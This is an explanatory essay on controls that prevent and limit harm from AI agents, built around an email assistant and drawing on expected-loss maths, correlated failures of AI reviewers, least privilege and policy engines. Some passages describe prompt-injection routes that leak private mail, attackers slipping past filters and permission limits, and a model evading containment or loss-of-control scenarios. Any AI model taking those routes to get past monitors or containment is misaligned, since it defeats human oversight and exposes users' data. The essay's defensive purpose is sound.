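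A bow-tie diagram can make a system look safer than it is. Traditional bow-tie analysis assumes that controls fail independently, which is reasonable for a backup generator and a spare sensor. But an attacker inside the dam's network might use that access to defeat the intrusion detector, feed in false readings and silence the operators' alarms. Frempong-Kore and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether controls drawn as separate boxes share a network, a login system or a piece of software.

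### Expected loss

Engineers usually measure risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. For a system with several causes of unwanted behaviour, the expected loss per year is

expected loss = Σᵢ λᵢ × ℓᵢ

where λᵢ is the number of events per year from cause *i*, and ℓᵢ is the average loss per event from that cause. The average includes events that do no harm, which count as zero.

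A preventive control lowers λᵢ, usually for one cause or a few related ones. A limiting control lowers ℓᵢ, often for several causes at once, and can do so without changing a typical event. For example, if most misdirected messages are newsletters and one in a hundred is a takeover offer, nearly all of the average loss comes from the takeover offers. Keeping those away from the assistant would greatly reduce ℓᵢ but leave most leaks unchanged.

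### Dividing money between the two

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called spending that lowers the probability of a loss *self-protection*, and spending that lowers its size *self-insurance*. A burglar alarm is self-protection, while a safe for the jewellery is self-insurance. Self-insurance doesn't involve an insurance company. They analysed buying cover from one separately, as market insurance.

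Suppose an organisation faces one possible loss in a year. It spends *x* on prevention, which lowers the probability of the loss to *p*(*x*), and *y* on limiting, which lowers its size to *L*(*y*). Each extra pound achieves less than the one before. A risk-neutral organisation, which cares only about the average result, chooses *x* and *y* to minimise

*p*(*x*) × *L*(*y*) + *x* + *y*

If it spends something on both, the best amounts satisfy two first-order conditions:

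−*p*′(*x*) × *L*(*y*) = 1

−*p*(*x*) × *L*′(*y*) = 1

*p*′ and *L*′ are the rates at which spending changes the probability and the size of the loss. Both are negative, so the minus signs make the left-hand sides positive. The conditions mean that the last pound spent on either kind of control should reduce the expected loss by one pound. If even the first pound spent on one kind would save less than a pound, the organisation should spend nothing on it.

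The condition for prevention includes the size of the loss, and the condition for limiting includes the probability, so more of either control makes the other less valuable at the margin. Spending more on limiting reduces *L*(*y*), so a further cut in probability saves less. As *y* grows, the marginal benefit of *x* changes at the rate −*p*′(*x*) × *L*′(*y*), which is negative because both slopes are negative. The same expression gives the change in the marginal benefit of *y* as *x* grows.

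Suppose a leak has a 10% chance of happening in a year and would cost £200,000. A filter that halves the chance saves £10,000 a year on average. If a rule about recipients has already cut the cost of a leak to £40,000, the same filter saves only £2,000. Similarly, the rule saves £16,000 a year on its own but £8,000 if the filter is already in place. Each control still helps when the other is present. The filter halves the expected loss in either order, and together the two controls cut it from £20,000 to £2,000 a year.

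The costs of preventing an event and limiting its harm can also depend on each other. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) gives the example of a cybersecurity budget, where doing more prevention or recovery makes the other more expensive if they compete for the same staff, but cheaper if an upgrade provides information that both can use. A log of the assistant's requests, for instance, might help engineers improve a filter and trace leaked messages. If the saving is large enough, it can outweigh the effect in the first-order conditions, so that more spending on one justifies more spending on the other.

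The choice also depends on how the organisation measures risk. Many financial firms use *Value-at-Risk*. At the 95% level, this is the smallest amount that losses have at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. If the chance of a leak is below 5%, the Value-at-Risk is zero, however large the leak would be. Chong shows that an organisation minimising this measure plus the costs of its controls can always do best with prevention alone, limiting alone or neither. *Tail Value-at-Risk* averages the worst 5% of outcomes, so the size of a rare loss still counts, and the best plan may use both kinds of control. A board that asks only for the chance of an incident to stay below some threshold ignores the size of rare losses, as Value-at-Risk does, and gives engineers no reason to reduce the damage from the incidents that remain.

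### What risk aversion changes

Most people would accept a somewhat worse average result to avoid a very bad one, but this preference doesn't always lead them to spend more on prevention. Peter (2024) explains why in *The economics of self-protection*, a survey of research since Ehrlich and Becker.

Let *w* be initial wealth and *u* a utility function, which measures how much a person values each level of final wealth. For someone who is risk-averse, an extra pound matters more when they are poorer. With a loss of fixed size *L*, the first-order condition for prevention becomes

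−*p*′(*x*) × [*u*(*w* − *x*) − *u*(*w* − *x* − *L*)] = *p*(*x*) × *u*′(*w* − *x* − *L*) + (1 − *p*(*x*)) × *u*′(*w* − *x*)

The left-hand side is the benefit of making the loss less likely. The right-hand side is the cost of the money spent, which the person gives up whether or not the loss occurs. If utility is proportional to wealth, the equation reduces to the risk-neutral condition −*p*′(*x*) × *L* = 1. A risk-averse person gives more weight to avoiding the loss, but also to the money already spent if the loss happens anyway, and so may spend more or less on prevention than a risk-neutral person.

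In Peter's example, a person has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. Paying 30 for prevention would lower the chance to 35%. The last row of the table adds a case where the person instead spends the 30 on reducing the loss from 100 to about 54.

| Choice | Final wealth if the loss occurs | Final wealth if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 100 (65% chance) | 200 (35% chance) | 135 |
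| Spend 30 on prevention | 70 (35% chance) | 170 (65% chance) | 135 |
| Spend 30 on limiting | 116 (65% chance) | 170 (35% chance) | 135 |

The three choices (doing nothing, preventing the event and limiting its harm) have the same average outcome. Prevention makes the worst outcome less likely but also worse, so someone especially averse to very bad outcomes would refuse it. Limiting harm makes the worst outcome less bad and the best outcome less good, so any risk-averse person would prefer it to doing nothing.

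This pattern is fairly general. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, Hofmann and Peter (2016) find that when people can also save, a more risk-averse person always spends more on limiting a loss (self-insurance), but spends more on preventing it (self-protection) only if the loss is unlikely enough. Since serious failures of a deployed model should be rare, risk aversion probably favours spending more on both. But the threshold depends on people's preferences, and Peter warns that it is hard to determine in practice.

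The theory also assumes that the party that pays for the controls is the one that suffers the loss. When an assistant leaks a medical file, the patient suffers much of the harm. A company that counts only its own costs will spend too little on both kinds of control.

### How the two compare in practice

Preventing an event requires some knowledge of its cause. An engineer who has never heard of planted instructions will not train a model to resist them. Limiting harm requires knowledge of the possible harm, such as which recipients are safe and which messages would be most damaging. That knowledge can also be wrong. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes an accident in September 2008 at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. An electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate far above the "maximum credible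 incident" in an earlier risk analysis. The engineers had considered the consequences of a helium release but underestimated its size, and they changed the protective measures afterwards.

Both kinds of control have to be ready before an event, but they take effect at different times. A preventive control can act months before the event, as when a developer removes a poisoned document, or a moment before, as when a filter deletes a planted line. A limiting control can act only between the event and the harm. For an email, this may be less than a second, so a person who reads the log each evening can limit how many messages leak but cannot stop the first.

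Preventive controls are harder to test than controls that limit harm, because the tester has to reproduce the cause, and the event may be rare even then. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). That result applies only to inputs like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones. A year without incidents is also weak evidence that a preventive control works, because there may have been no attacks.

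An engineer can often test a limiting control without making the model misbehave. To check the rule about recipients, the engineer sends a forbidden request directly to the email tool and sees whether the tool blocks it. The result doesn't depend on why a model might send such a request. But the test covers only email. Private text might also leave in a calendar invitation or a web link, and the engineer has to think of those routes separately.

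Either kind of control can make people careless. Ehrlich and Becker discussed a version of this problem in market insurance, called *moral hazard*. If an insurer can't observe how careful its customers are, they have less reason to take care, because insurance serves to "narrow the differences between incomes in different states" (quoted by Healthcare Economist). An organisation that limits its own losses is in a slightly different position because it still bears whatever loss remains. It may be sensible for it to spend less on prevention, since prevention now saves less. Spending less becomes careless if the limits don't work as well as the organisation believes, or if the remaining loss falls on someone else.

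Successful prevention, by contrast, can make people overconfident in a model. The OWASP AI Exchange warns of *overreliance*, where users trust a model too much, and *excessive agency*, where engineers trust it too much and give it more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should have. Suppose the email assistant makes no mistakes for a year, so its owner connects it to the company's bank account. If unwanted requests are now a tenth as frequent but each does ten times as much damage on average, the expected loss is unchanged.

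### Where the event is placed

Whether a control counts as preventive or limiting depends on what the analyst calls the event. The OWASP AI Exchange, for example, groups least privilege with the controls that limit effects, but states in its explanation of oversight that least privilege restricts the model's actions "and therefore is preventative".

In the email assistant example, the same permission check can be described as limiting harm or as preventing an event. A planted instruction leads the model to call the email tool to forward private mail to a stranger. The tool checks the address and blocks the request because the user has not approved that address. If the event is defined as the model's request, it has already happened and the check limits its harm to zero, but if it is defined as the message leaving the mailbox, the check prevents it.

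The expected loss is the same under both descriptions. Suppose the model makes 20 such requests a year, the check wrongly lets 10% through, and each message that leaves costs £5,000.

- With the event at the request, there are 20 events a year with an average loss of £500, which gives £10,000.
- With the event at the departure, there are 2 events a year with an average loss of £5,000, which also gives £10,000.

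The analyst only has to avoid counting the check twice. Multiplying 2 events by £500 would give £1,000, a tenth of the true figure.

In other systems, whether a control is preventive or limiting also depends on which event is chosen. Frempong-Kore and colleagues treat the manual override as a limiting control because they define the event as the loss of control over the gates. If they had chosen a downstream flood instead, the override would have been preventive. Chong classes access controls as self-protection, which makes sense if the loss is a break-in. He also cites earlier work on measures that lower both the probability and the size of a loss.

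Placing the event at the model's output or attempted action has practical advantages. Very different causes produce the same visible result at that point. What follows depends largely on ordinary software and on people, whose behaviour engineers can specify more precisely than a model's. Refused requests also count as events, so somebody has a reason to record and investigate them. If only sent messages counted, a month with 50 refused requests would look uneventful, even though something was clearly wrong with the model or its inputs.

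Some forms of least privilege prevent a particular event even on this definition. If the assistant has no tool for sending mail, it cannot make the request. But the planted instruction might still lead it to put a false statement in the morning summary, so removing the tool reduces the harm from unwanted behaviour as a whole without removing the cause.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Recovery does little to limit harm when the damage is permanent. An administrator can restore a deleted folder from a backup, but nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked medical file. Permanent damage is not always severe, however. A leaked newsletter cannot be recalled either, but the leak does little harm.

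Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, use both dimensions to rank cases in which people lose control of an AI system. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm. The researchers placed 12 scenarios from the literature on these two scales, using economic impact as a proxy, and identified three degrees:

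- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. It falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for events of national significance.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

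The scales are arbitrary and the boundaries are approximate. The email leak would be a deviation, because the owner can disconnect the assistant and stop further leaks even though the first message can't be recalled. Limiting controls can therefore help a lot with deviations, and they may determine whether a bounded loss of control stays bounded. They couldn't help after a strict loss of control, because nobody would be left to recover.

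Even an extinction would take time, which leaves room for defences after the start. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in depth against human extinction*, consider three layers of defence. As the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, summarises the paper, *prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* stops it from reaching global scale, and *resilience* stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

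P(extinction) = P(start) × P(global scale, given a start) × P(everyone dies, given global scale)

If the three probabilities were 20%, 50% and 2%, their product would be 0.2%. Halving any one of them, such as cutting 50% to 25% or 2% to 1%, would reduce the product to 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. The formula alone is not enough to decide how much to invest in each, because one probability may be far harder to halve than another.

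There is a serious case for putting most effort into prevention when the harm could be permanent. People often improve safety by learning from accidents, which they can't do after an accident that kills everyone. Preventing a catastrophe also avoids the deaths it would cause before it reached global scale, whereas resilience helps only once most of the damage is done. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different places would withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and other global catastrophes, found nowhere that was resilient against all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but it would still need continued trade and cooperation. An AI system working against the survivors could be harder to withstand than a volcanic eruption because it could adapt to their plans.

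Prevention is never complete, and even a small yearly risk adds up. A 0.1% chance each year becomes almost 10% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%). Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunctions could still cause a loss of control even if researchers had worked out how to give AI systems the right goals. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put more capable systems into important roles with wider access, until a single malfunction could be enough to cause a loss of control. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely this is.

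*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five industries with catastrophic hazards: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combined probability estimates for ordinary risks with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Touzet and colleagues want the same for advanced AI but point out that current models are too opaque to support strong guarantees, so they call for research into AI systems that engineers can prove to be safe. Until such systems exist, nobody can guarantee that prevention alone will be enough.

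Prevention also depends on every developer taking part. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling what gets built and who has access to it becomes less feasible as the number of capable developers grows. They recommend also reducing the harm that a given AI capability does once it has spread, through measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy their effects. For example, society could strengthen the computer systems that an AI-assisted attacker might target. This would help regardless of who built the model, but it takes time and works best for harms that people can foresee.

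People disagree partly because they have different limiting controls in mind. Restoring a backup is useless against permanent harm, but a control that acts between the event and the harm can be as valuable as prevention. For example, if an email tool holds each message until the user confirms it, an irreversible disclosure can be stopped after the model has misbehaved. On a larger scale, Stix and colleagues recommend restricting what AI systems can affect and preparing emergency plans that people can carry out quickly, along with rigorous testing before deployment.

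These later controls help only to the extent that they still work once prevention has failed, which is why the probabilities after the first in the extinction formula are conditional. A containment system might stop 99% of ordinary malfunctions but very few escape attempts by a model that had learned to evade its developers' tests, because the same skills could help it get past the containment. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of the tests and the containment as if they were independent would greatly underestimate the risk.

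## Why one control can address several causes

Poisoned training text, a planted instruction and a mistyped address each need their own preventive measures, but all three can lead the email assistant to make the same request to send private text to an outsider. If the email tool is allowed to send only to approved addresses, it checks the address after the assistant makes the request, and the result doesn't depend on how the address got there.

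The rule can also stop leaks whose causes nobody foresaw. An engineer who had never heard of prompt injection could have written it, and it would still have blocked the planted instruction.

### When the argument holds

A control can work against several causes if it meets three conditions:

- It lies on the path that all the causes share.
- It works without anyone knowing which cause was responsible.
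- It does not fail for the same reason as the model.

The recipient rule applies to everything sent through the email tool. It has no effect on a false sentence in the morning summary or on private text sent in a calendar invitation. An engineer can cover more routes by moving the check further from the assistant, for example to a gateway that handles all its outgoing traffic. But less information about what the user asked for may be available there.

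The rule also works without anyone knowing why the model misbehaved, because it only checks whether an address is on the list. A filter that searches incoming mail for planted instructions has to recognise an attack, so it does nothing about an administrator's typing error. Many controls fall between these two. For example, a person who reviews outgoing messages doesn't need to know why the model wrote them, but does need to recognise which ones are private.

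A system prompt instruction never to write to strangers fails the last condition, because it relies on the same model that may have been misled. The OWASP AI Exchange states that "Policies in system prompts are not enforceable controls". Ordinary software can fail this condition too. If the email tool built its approved list from the addresses in the system prompt, the mistyped address would be on the list and the rule would let the leak through. The rule would still block an address from a planted instruction, so a control can be independent of one cause but not of another.

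### A numerical comparison

Suppose the email assistant has 0.6 harmful events a year from prompt injection, 2.0 from its own mistakes and 0.4 from configuration errors. If each event costs £100, the expected loss is £300 a year. These figures are invented to show what the choice between two controls depends on.

The organisation could buy a filter that stops 90% of injections. That would leave 0.06 injection events a year and every event with another cause, so the expected loss would fall to £246. Or it could make the assistant's access read-only, so that it can summarise mail but not send, change or delete it. Some harm would remain, because a wrong summary can still mislead the user. If read-only access cut the average loss from every cause by 60%, the expected loss would fall to £120.

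The result changes if an injection costs £1,000, perhaps because attackers choose the most valuable messages.

| Control | Expected loss if an injection costs £100 | Expected loss if an injection costs £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | £300 | £840 |
| Filter | £246 | £300 |
| Read-only access | £120 | £336 |
| Both | £98 | £120 |

The filter is now slightly better, even though it addresses only one of the three causes. The two controls are equally good when an injection costs £800. Below that, the broad control is better because a larger share of the loss comes from causes the filter doesn't affect. Above it, injection causes so much of the loss that removing 90% of injection losses saves more than removing 60% of all losses.

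This comparison assumes that the organisation has listed every cause. Suppose it has overlooked some, such as drift, that cause another 0.6 events a year, each losing £100. Both controls then leave an expected loss of £360, even if each injection loses £1,000. An organisation that doubts its list of causes therefore has a reason to prefer the broad control when the figures are close. The comparison also leaves out what the controls cost and how they limit the assistant's usefulness. Read-only access might be free to set up but useless to someone who bought the assistant to answer mail.

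### What published mappings count

Several organisations publish tables that match controls to the threats they address. Many controls appear next to several threats, as we would expect if one control can address several causes.

A December 2025 edition of the OWASP AI Exchange lists 18 threats, of which seven are attacks on the integrity of a model's behaviour. The Exchange applies its whole group of limiting controls to unwanted behaviour in general, so every control in the group could be counted as addressing those seven attacks and the four causes that involve no attacker, eleven in total. Explainability, bias testing and least privilege would all get this same count, even though explaining why a model sent an email does not prevent the model from sending it.

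MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI and measures against them. In PromptRiskDB's unofficial copy of the data, *Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration* lists limits on an agent's permissions as a measure against seven techniques, and *Segmentation of AI Agent Components* lists the separation of an agent's tools and data sources as a measure against six. These counts can change quickly, because MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and reports adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques (MITRE, 2026). A control's count could therefore rise without the control protecting anyone better.

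The research organisation RAND lists restricting a model's interface to authorised users as a control for five threats. Three of the five are kinds of broken authentication or authorisation, which another list might have combined into one.

Google's risk map covers 15 risks. Google has contributed parts of the underlying framework to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Google's *Controls* lists the risks that each control addresses, and Google's *Risks* lists the controls for each risk. The two pages give different counts, although the counts should match.

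| Control | Risks matched on the controls page | Risks matched on the risks page |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing against hostile inputs | 5 | 2 |
| Checking outputs | 4 | 5 |
| Limiting an agent's permissions | 3 | 2 |
| Asking the user to approve actions | 2 | 1 |
| Checking inputs | 1 | 1 |

Of these controls, training and testing against hostile inputs, a preventive measure, is listed for the most risks on the controls page. On the risks page, the control listed for the most risks is output checking, which acts after the model has gone wrong. Both pages list input checks for only one risk, prompt injection, which fits the argument that such filters are narrow.

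The counts also depend on how finely a list divides its risks. Google's single entry for "rogue actions" covers an agent's own planning mistakes as well as actions caused by prompt injection, poisoning or evasion. If Google split that entry into four, the count for agent permissions on the controls page would rise from three to six.

A count also doesn't measure how often a threat occurs, how much harm it does or how much of that harm the control removes. In the numerical comparison, the filter would score one and read-only access would score three, whether an injection cost £100 or £1,000. The mappings are more useful as checklists, because a threat with no control listed beside it is an obvious gap.

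### Layers of protection

Chemical engineers use *layers of protection analysis* to estimate how much several safeguards achieve together. The analyst starts with one initiating event, such as a valve sticking open, and multiplies its yearly frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed:

frequency of harm = frequency of event × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Analysts usually work with round figures, such as *q* = 0.1 or 0.01 for a layer.

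The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so the method has strict rules about which safeguards count. A safeguard must be able to stop the harm by itself, regardless of what started the event or whether any other layer has failed, and the analyst must be able to verify this. For example, if a tank overfills because its level sensor sticks, an alarm that uses the same sensor will not sound, so the analyst does not count it, even if the alarm itself has no fault.

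The same calculation works for the email assistant. Suppose the model makes three unwanted requests a year to send private mail, the recipient rule misses one in ten, and the user, who has to confirm each message, wrongly approves one in ten of those the rule misses. The expected number of leaks is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years.

If the assistant writes the description shown on the confirmation screen, a misled model may describe the leak as a routine reply. The user's approval then partly depends on the component that has failed. The OWASP AI Exchange warns against letting agents write their own requests for consent. A strict analyst would not count the confirmation step, which would raise the estimate to 0.3 leaks a year. If the screen instead showed the actual recipient and text, the analyst could count the step again, provided users read what they approve.

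*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example of how much independence matters. Suppose harm occurs only if ten safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is one in ten, the same as with only one of them. A single safeguard that failed one time in a hundred would then be better than all ten.

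Real safeguards usually fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe the overlap with a *beta factor*, one of the measures that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) mentions in its discussion of common-cause failure. The factor β is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause affecting all the safeguards at once. For *n* similar safeguards that each fail with probability *q*, a simple approximation is

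P(all fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

With ten safeguards, *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the probability of harm is about 0.001. A shared cause behind only 1% of the failures makes harm ten million times as likely as it would be under full independence. Adding more safeguards of the same kind would hardly help, because they affect only the second term, which is already negligible.

Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable safeguard can be the better addition if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance of harm. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

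Researchers compared seven methods of making models safe, such as training on human feedback, against seven conditions that could defeat them. They tentatively found that many of the methods share weaknesses. The comparison was theoretical and left out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from an imperfect model. It therefore supports looking beyond training methods but doesn't show how well the alternatives work.

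### Why failures coincide

Failures can coincide even when nobody has wired two safeguards to the same sensor, because some situations are difficult for both. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula for software that one AI model writes and another checks. The same reasoning applies to an agent and the model that reviews its actions. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the agent goes wrong in situation *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer misses the error. If chance alone decides the outcomes once the situation is fixed, the probability that an error gets through is

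P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

E is the average over all situations. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the agent and the reviewer tend to have trouble with the same situations.

For example, suppose 10% of situations are hard. The agent makes an error in 20% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest, and the reviewer misses 50% of errors in hard situations and 5% in the rest. Averaged over all situations, the rates are 2.9% for the agent and 9.5% for the reviewer. Multiplying these averages would give an undetected error in 0.28% of situations. The true figure is 1.05%, nearly four times as high, because most of the agent's errors occur where the reviewer is weakest.

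The best-known evidence comes from an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities work independently from the same specification to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, and ran the 48 that passed the entry test on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429.

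Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Faulty programs often failed on exactly the same inputs even when they were written in different languages, as did 81 of the 146 such pairs that the researchers could compare.

Combining programs still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every group of three, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. But the 95th percentile barely changed, falling from 429 failures to 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one member made, but not those that two members shared.

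The experiment used a single specification, but a broader study also suggests that programs do not fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups in which one model wrote all the programs achieved less than 30%.

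Copies of the same model can be nearly worthless as second opinions. If *N* forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

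Choosing another company's model may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The models had probably seen some of the answers in training, which may have affected the figures. Developers also train on much of the same public text, so the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they have different blind spots.

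The overlap seems to grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the comparison has to allow for chance. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). A basic measure of similarity is

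*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, *k* would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for the models' confidence and whether two wrong answers were the same. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The study used models from early 2025 or before and measured mistakes on test questions, so it doesn't show how often a current model would miss another's harmful action.

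*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the protective layers around an agent fail independently enough to give real assurance. Ghanem proposes measuring this independence for each pair of agent and reviewer models by comparing how often the reviewer misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. Equal rates suggest independence, and a higher miss rate on the agent's own errors means the two models share weaknesses. The test needs repeating whenever either model changes.

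Ordinary software is more promising as an independent check, because it is not trained on the same text as the model. A program that compares addresses does not follow instructions planted in a message. But, as Ghanem points out about such tools in general, it covers only the faults it was written for. The recipient rule would approve a message to a colleague that contained someone else's medical details, whereas a reviewing model might detect the problem. Using both makes sense, provided that anyone estimating the combined risk tests whether the two fail on the same cases before multiplying their failure rates.

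### Attackers who adapt

One objection to relying on limits is that an attacker will study them and use whatever is still permitted. If the email assistant can write only to people in the user's address book, the attacker can exchange emails with the user under a pretext, get into the address book and then send the planted instruction. The OWASP AI Exchange acknowledges that checking tool calls does not prevent misuse of a tool the agent is allowed to use. A series of permitted steps can also add up to a violation. For example, an assistant limited to one attachment per message can send a whole folder over several weeks.

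Past success at stopping an attacker can give false confidence. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker uses the first 100 failures to design the next attempt. A risk model that treats each attempt as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

The objection is correct that a limit may reduce losses from attackers by less than it reduces losses from accidents. Suppose attackers adapt, so that read-only access cuts injection losses by only 20% but still cuts other losses by 60%. If an injection costs £100, the expected loss with read-only access rises from £120 to £144, still well below the filter's £246. If an injection costs £1,000, it rises from £336 to £576, much more than the filter's £300. But attackers also adapt to filters, by rewording their instructions. If the filter stopped 45% of injections instead of 90%, its expected loss would be £570, almost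 the same as with read-only access.

Adaptation therefore weakens both controls, but in different ways. An injection that gets past the filter can use all the access the assistant has. If a permission limit is in place, an injection that gets past the model's defences can trigger only the actions the limit allows. An engineer can list those actions in advance and judge how harmful they would be. The limit offers little protection if it still allows a very damaging action.

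### One control for everything

A shared control can also become a single point of failure. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends a central policy engine, a program outside the agent that approves or refuses every tool call, data access and outgoing message. The engine can limit harm from many causes, but a mistake in its rules could remove the protection against all of them at once. Backups may similarly fail to protect data if an agent has permission to delete both.

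The average loss may hide this problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a faulty update gives the email assistant full access for a year without anyone noticing. If every event costs £100, the expected loss under read-only access rises only from £120 to £129 (0.95 × 120 + 0.05 × 300). But in a year with the fault, the expected loss is £300. Adding the filter reduces this only to £246, because the filter addresses one cause. A second broad control that worked in a different way would help more. So would a routine test that sends a forbidden request and raises an alarm if it succeeds, because the organisation might then discover the fault within a day.

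Designers also have to decide what happens when the control stops working. The OWASP AI Exchange advises that the policy engine *fail closed*, meaning the system refuses every action if it can't reach the engine. For the email assistant, an outage would then delay mail instead of exposing it. But refusing every action is not always safe. If the same design controlled the gates of a dam, an outage could keep them shut during a flood, so the operators would need another way to open them.

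A shared AI model is a less visible single point of failure. If the agent, the reviewer and the monitor all run on the same model, an attacker who poisons it may compromise every check at once. Ghanem argues that someone must therefore be able to halt the system from outside the shared model. A simple independent program can trigger the halt, but a person has to set its thresholds and take responsibility for the decision to trust it.

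## Limiting what a model can reach and do

Read-only access and a list of approved recipients are examples of least privilege, a principle that security engineers have long applied to employees and ordinary programs. Agents are harder to limit because their tasks change from one request to the next and nobody knows in advance which tools they will call.

### Least privilege step by step

The OWASP AI Exchange lists many ways to narrow a model's access. For the email assistant, an engineer might combine five of them:

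1. The assistant acts with the rights of the user it serves, so it can't open a colleague's mailbox. If the user asks it to share a file, the software also checks whether the recipients may see that file.
2. The engineer cuts those rights down to the task. The user can delete messages, but an assistant that writes a morning summary only needs to read them.
3. The software refuses anything the engineer has not explicitly allowed. If someone connects a calendar, the assistant can't use it until the engineer grants permission.
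4. Permissions expire. When the user asks the assistant to send a contract, its permission to send ends once the message has gone, or at noon if it hasn't. An instruction planted in an afternoon email arrives too late to use it.
5. Permissions narrow when untrusted content enters. Once the assistant has opened a message from a stranger, the software withdraws its sending tools until the task is over.

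The last step would severely limit the usefulness of an assistant whose job is to answer strangers, so the engineer has to weigh the risk against the product's purpose.

A person or program also has to translate each request into permissions. An engineer can do this in advance for a fixed role, such as reviewing code. For open-ended requests, another language model can propose the permissions. This is more flexible, but the model may leave out something the task needs. This approach is safest when the model sees only the user's request, because text planted in the user's mailbox then can't influence which permissions it proposes.

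The OWASP AI Exchange points out that users have little incentive to set tight limits on an agent's permissions. Working out what a task needs takes time, and the task fails if they leave out a permission it needs. One compromise is to keep a general agent for everyday work and give the most dangerous permissions, such as running commands, to separate agents. An agent that passes work to another should pass on only a subset of its own permissions.

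### One request through the policy check

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a signed contract to a client. While reading the thread, the model meets a planted line and requests a different action, forwarding the latest ten messages to an outsider. With a policy check outside the model, the request goes through these stages:

1. The model writes a request that names the tool, the recipient and the content. It doesn't hold the password to the mail server.
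2. A program between the model and the tool intercepts the request. It rejects any request in the wrong format, such as one with an unknown field.
3. The program adds facts that the model can't alter, including the user's identity, the current task and whether untrusted text has entered the session. The identity has to come from the login, because a misled model could name a different user.
4. A policy engine compares the request with the rules. This task allows one message to the client, so the engine refuses the forwarding.
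5. The program logs the refusal and tells the model only that the answer was no. If the engine had approved the request, the program would have obtained a short-lived credential for that action alone, and the mail server would have checked it again.

A check on single requests can miss a series of small ones. Suppose the policy allows at most ten attachments to outsiders. If *a*ᵢ is the number of attachments in message *i*, the engine keeps a running total and approves message *n* only if

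*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ 10

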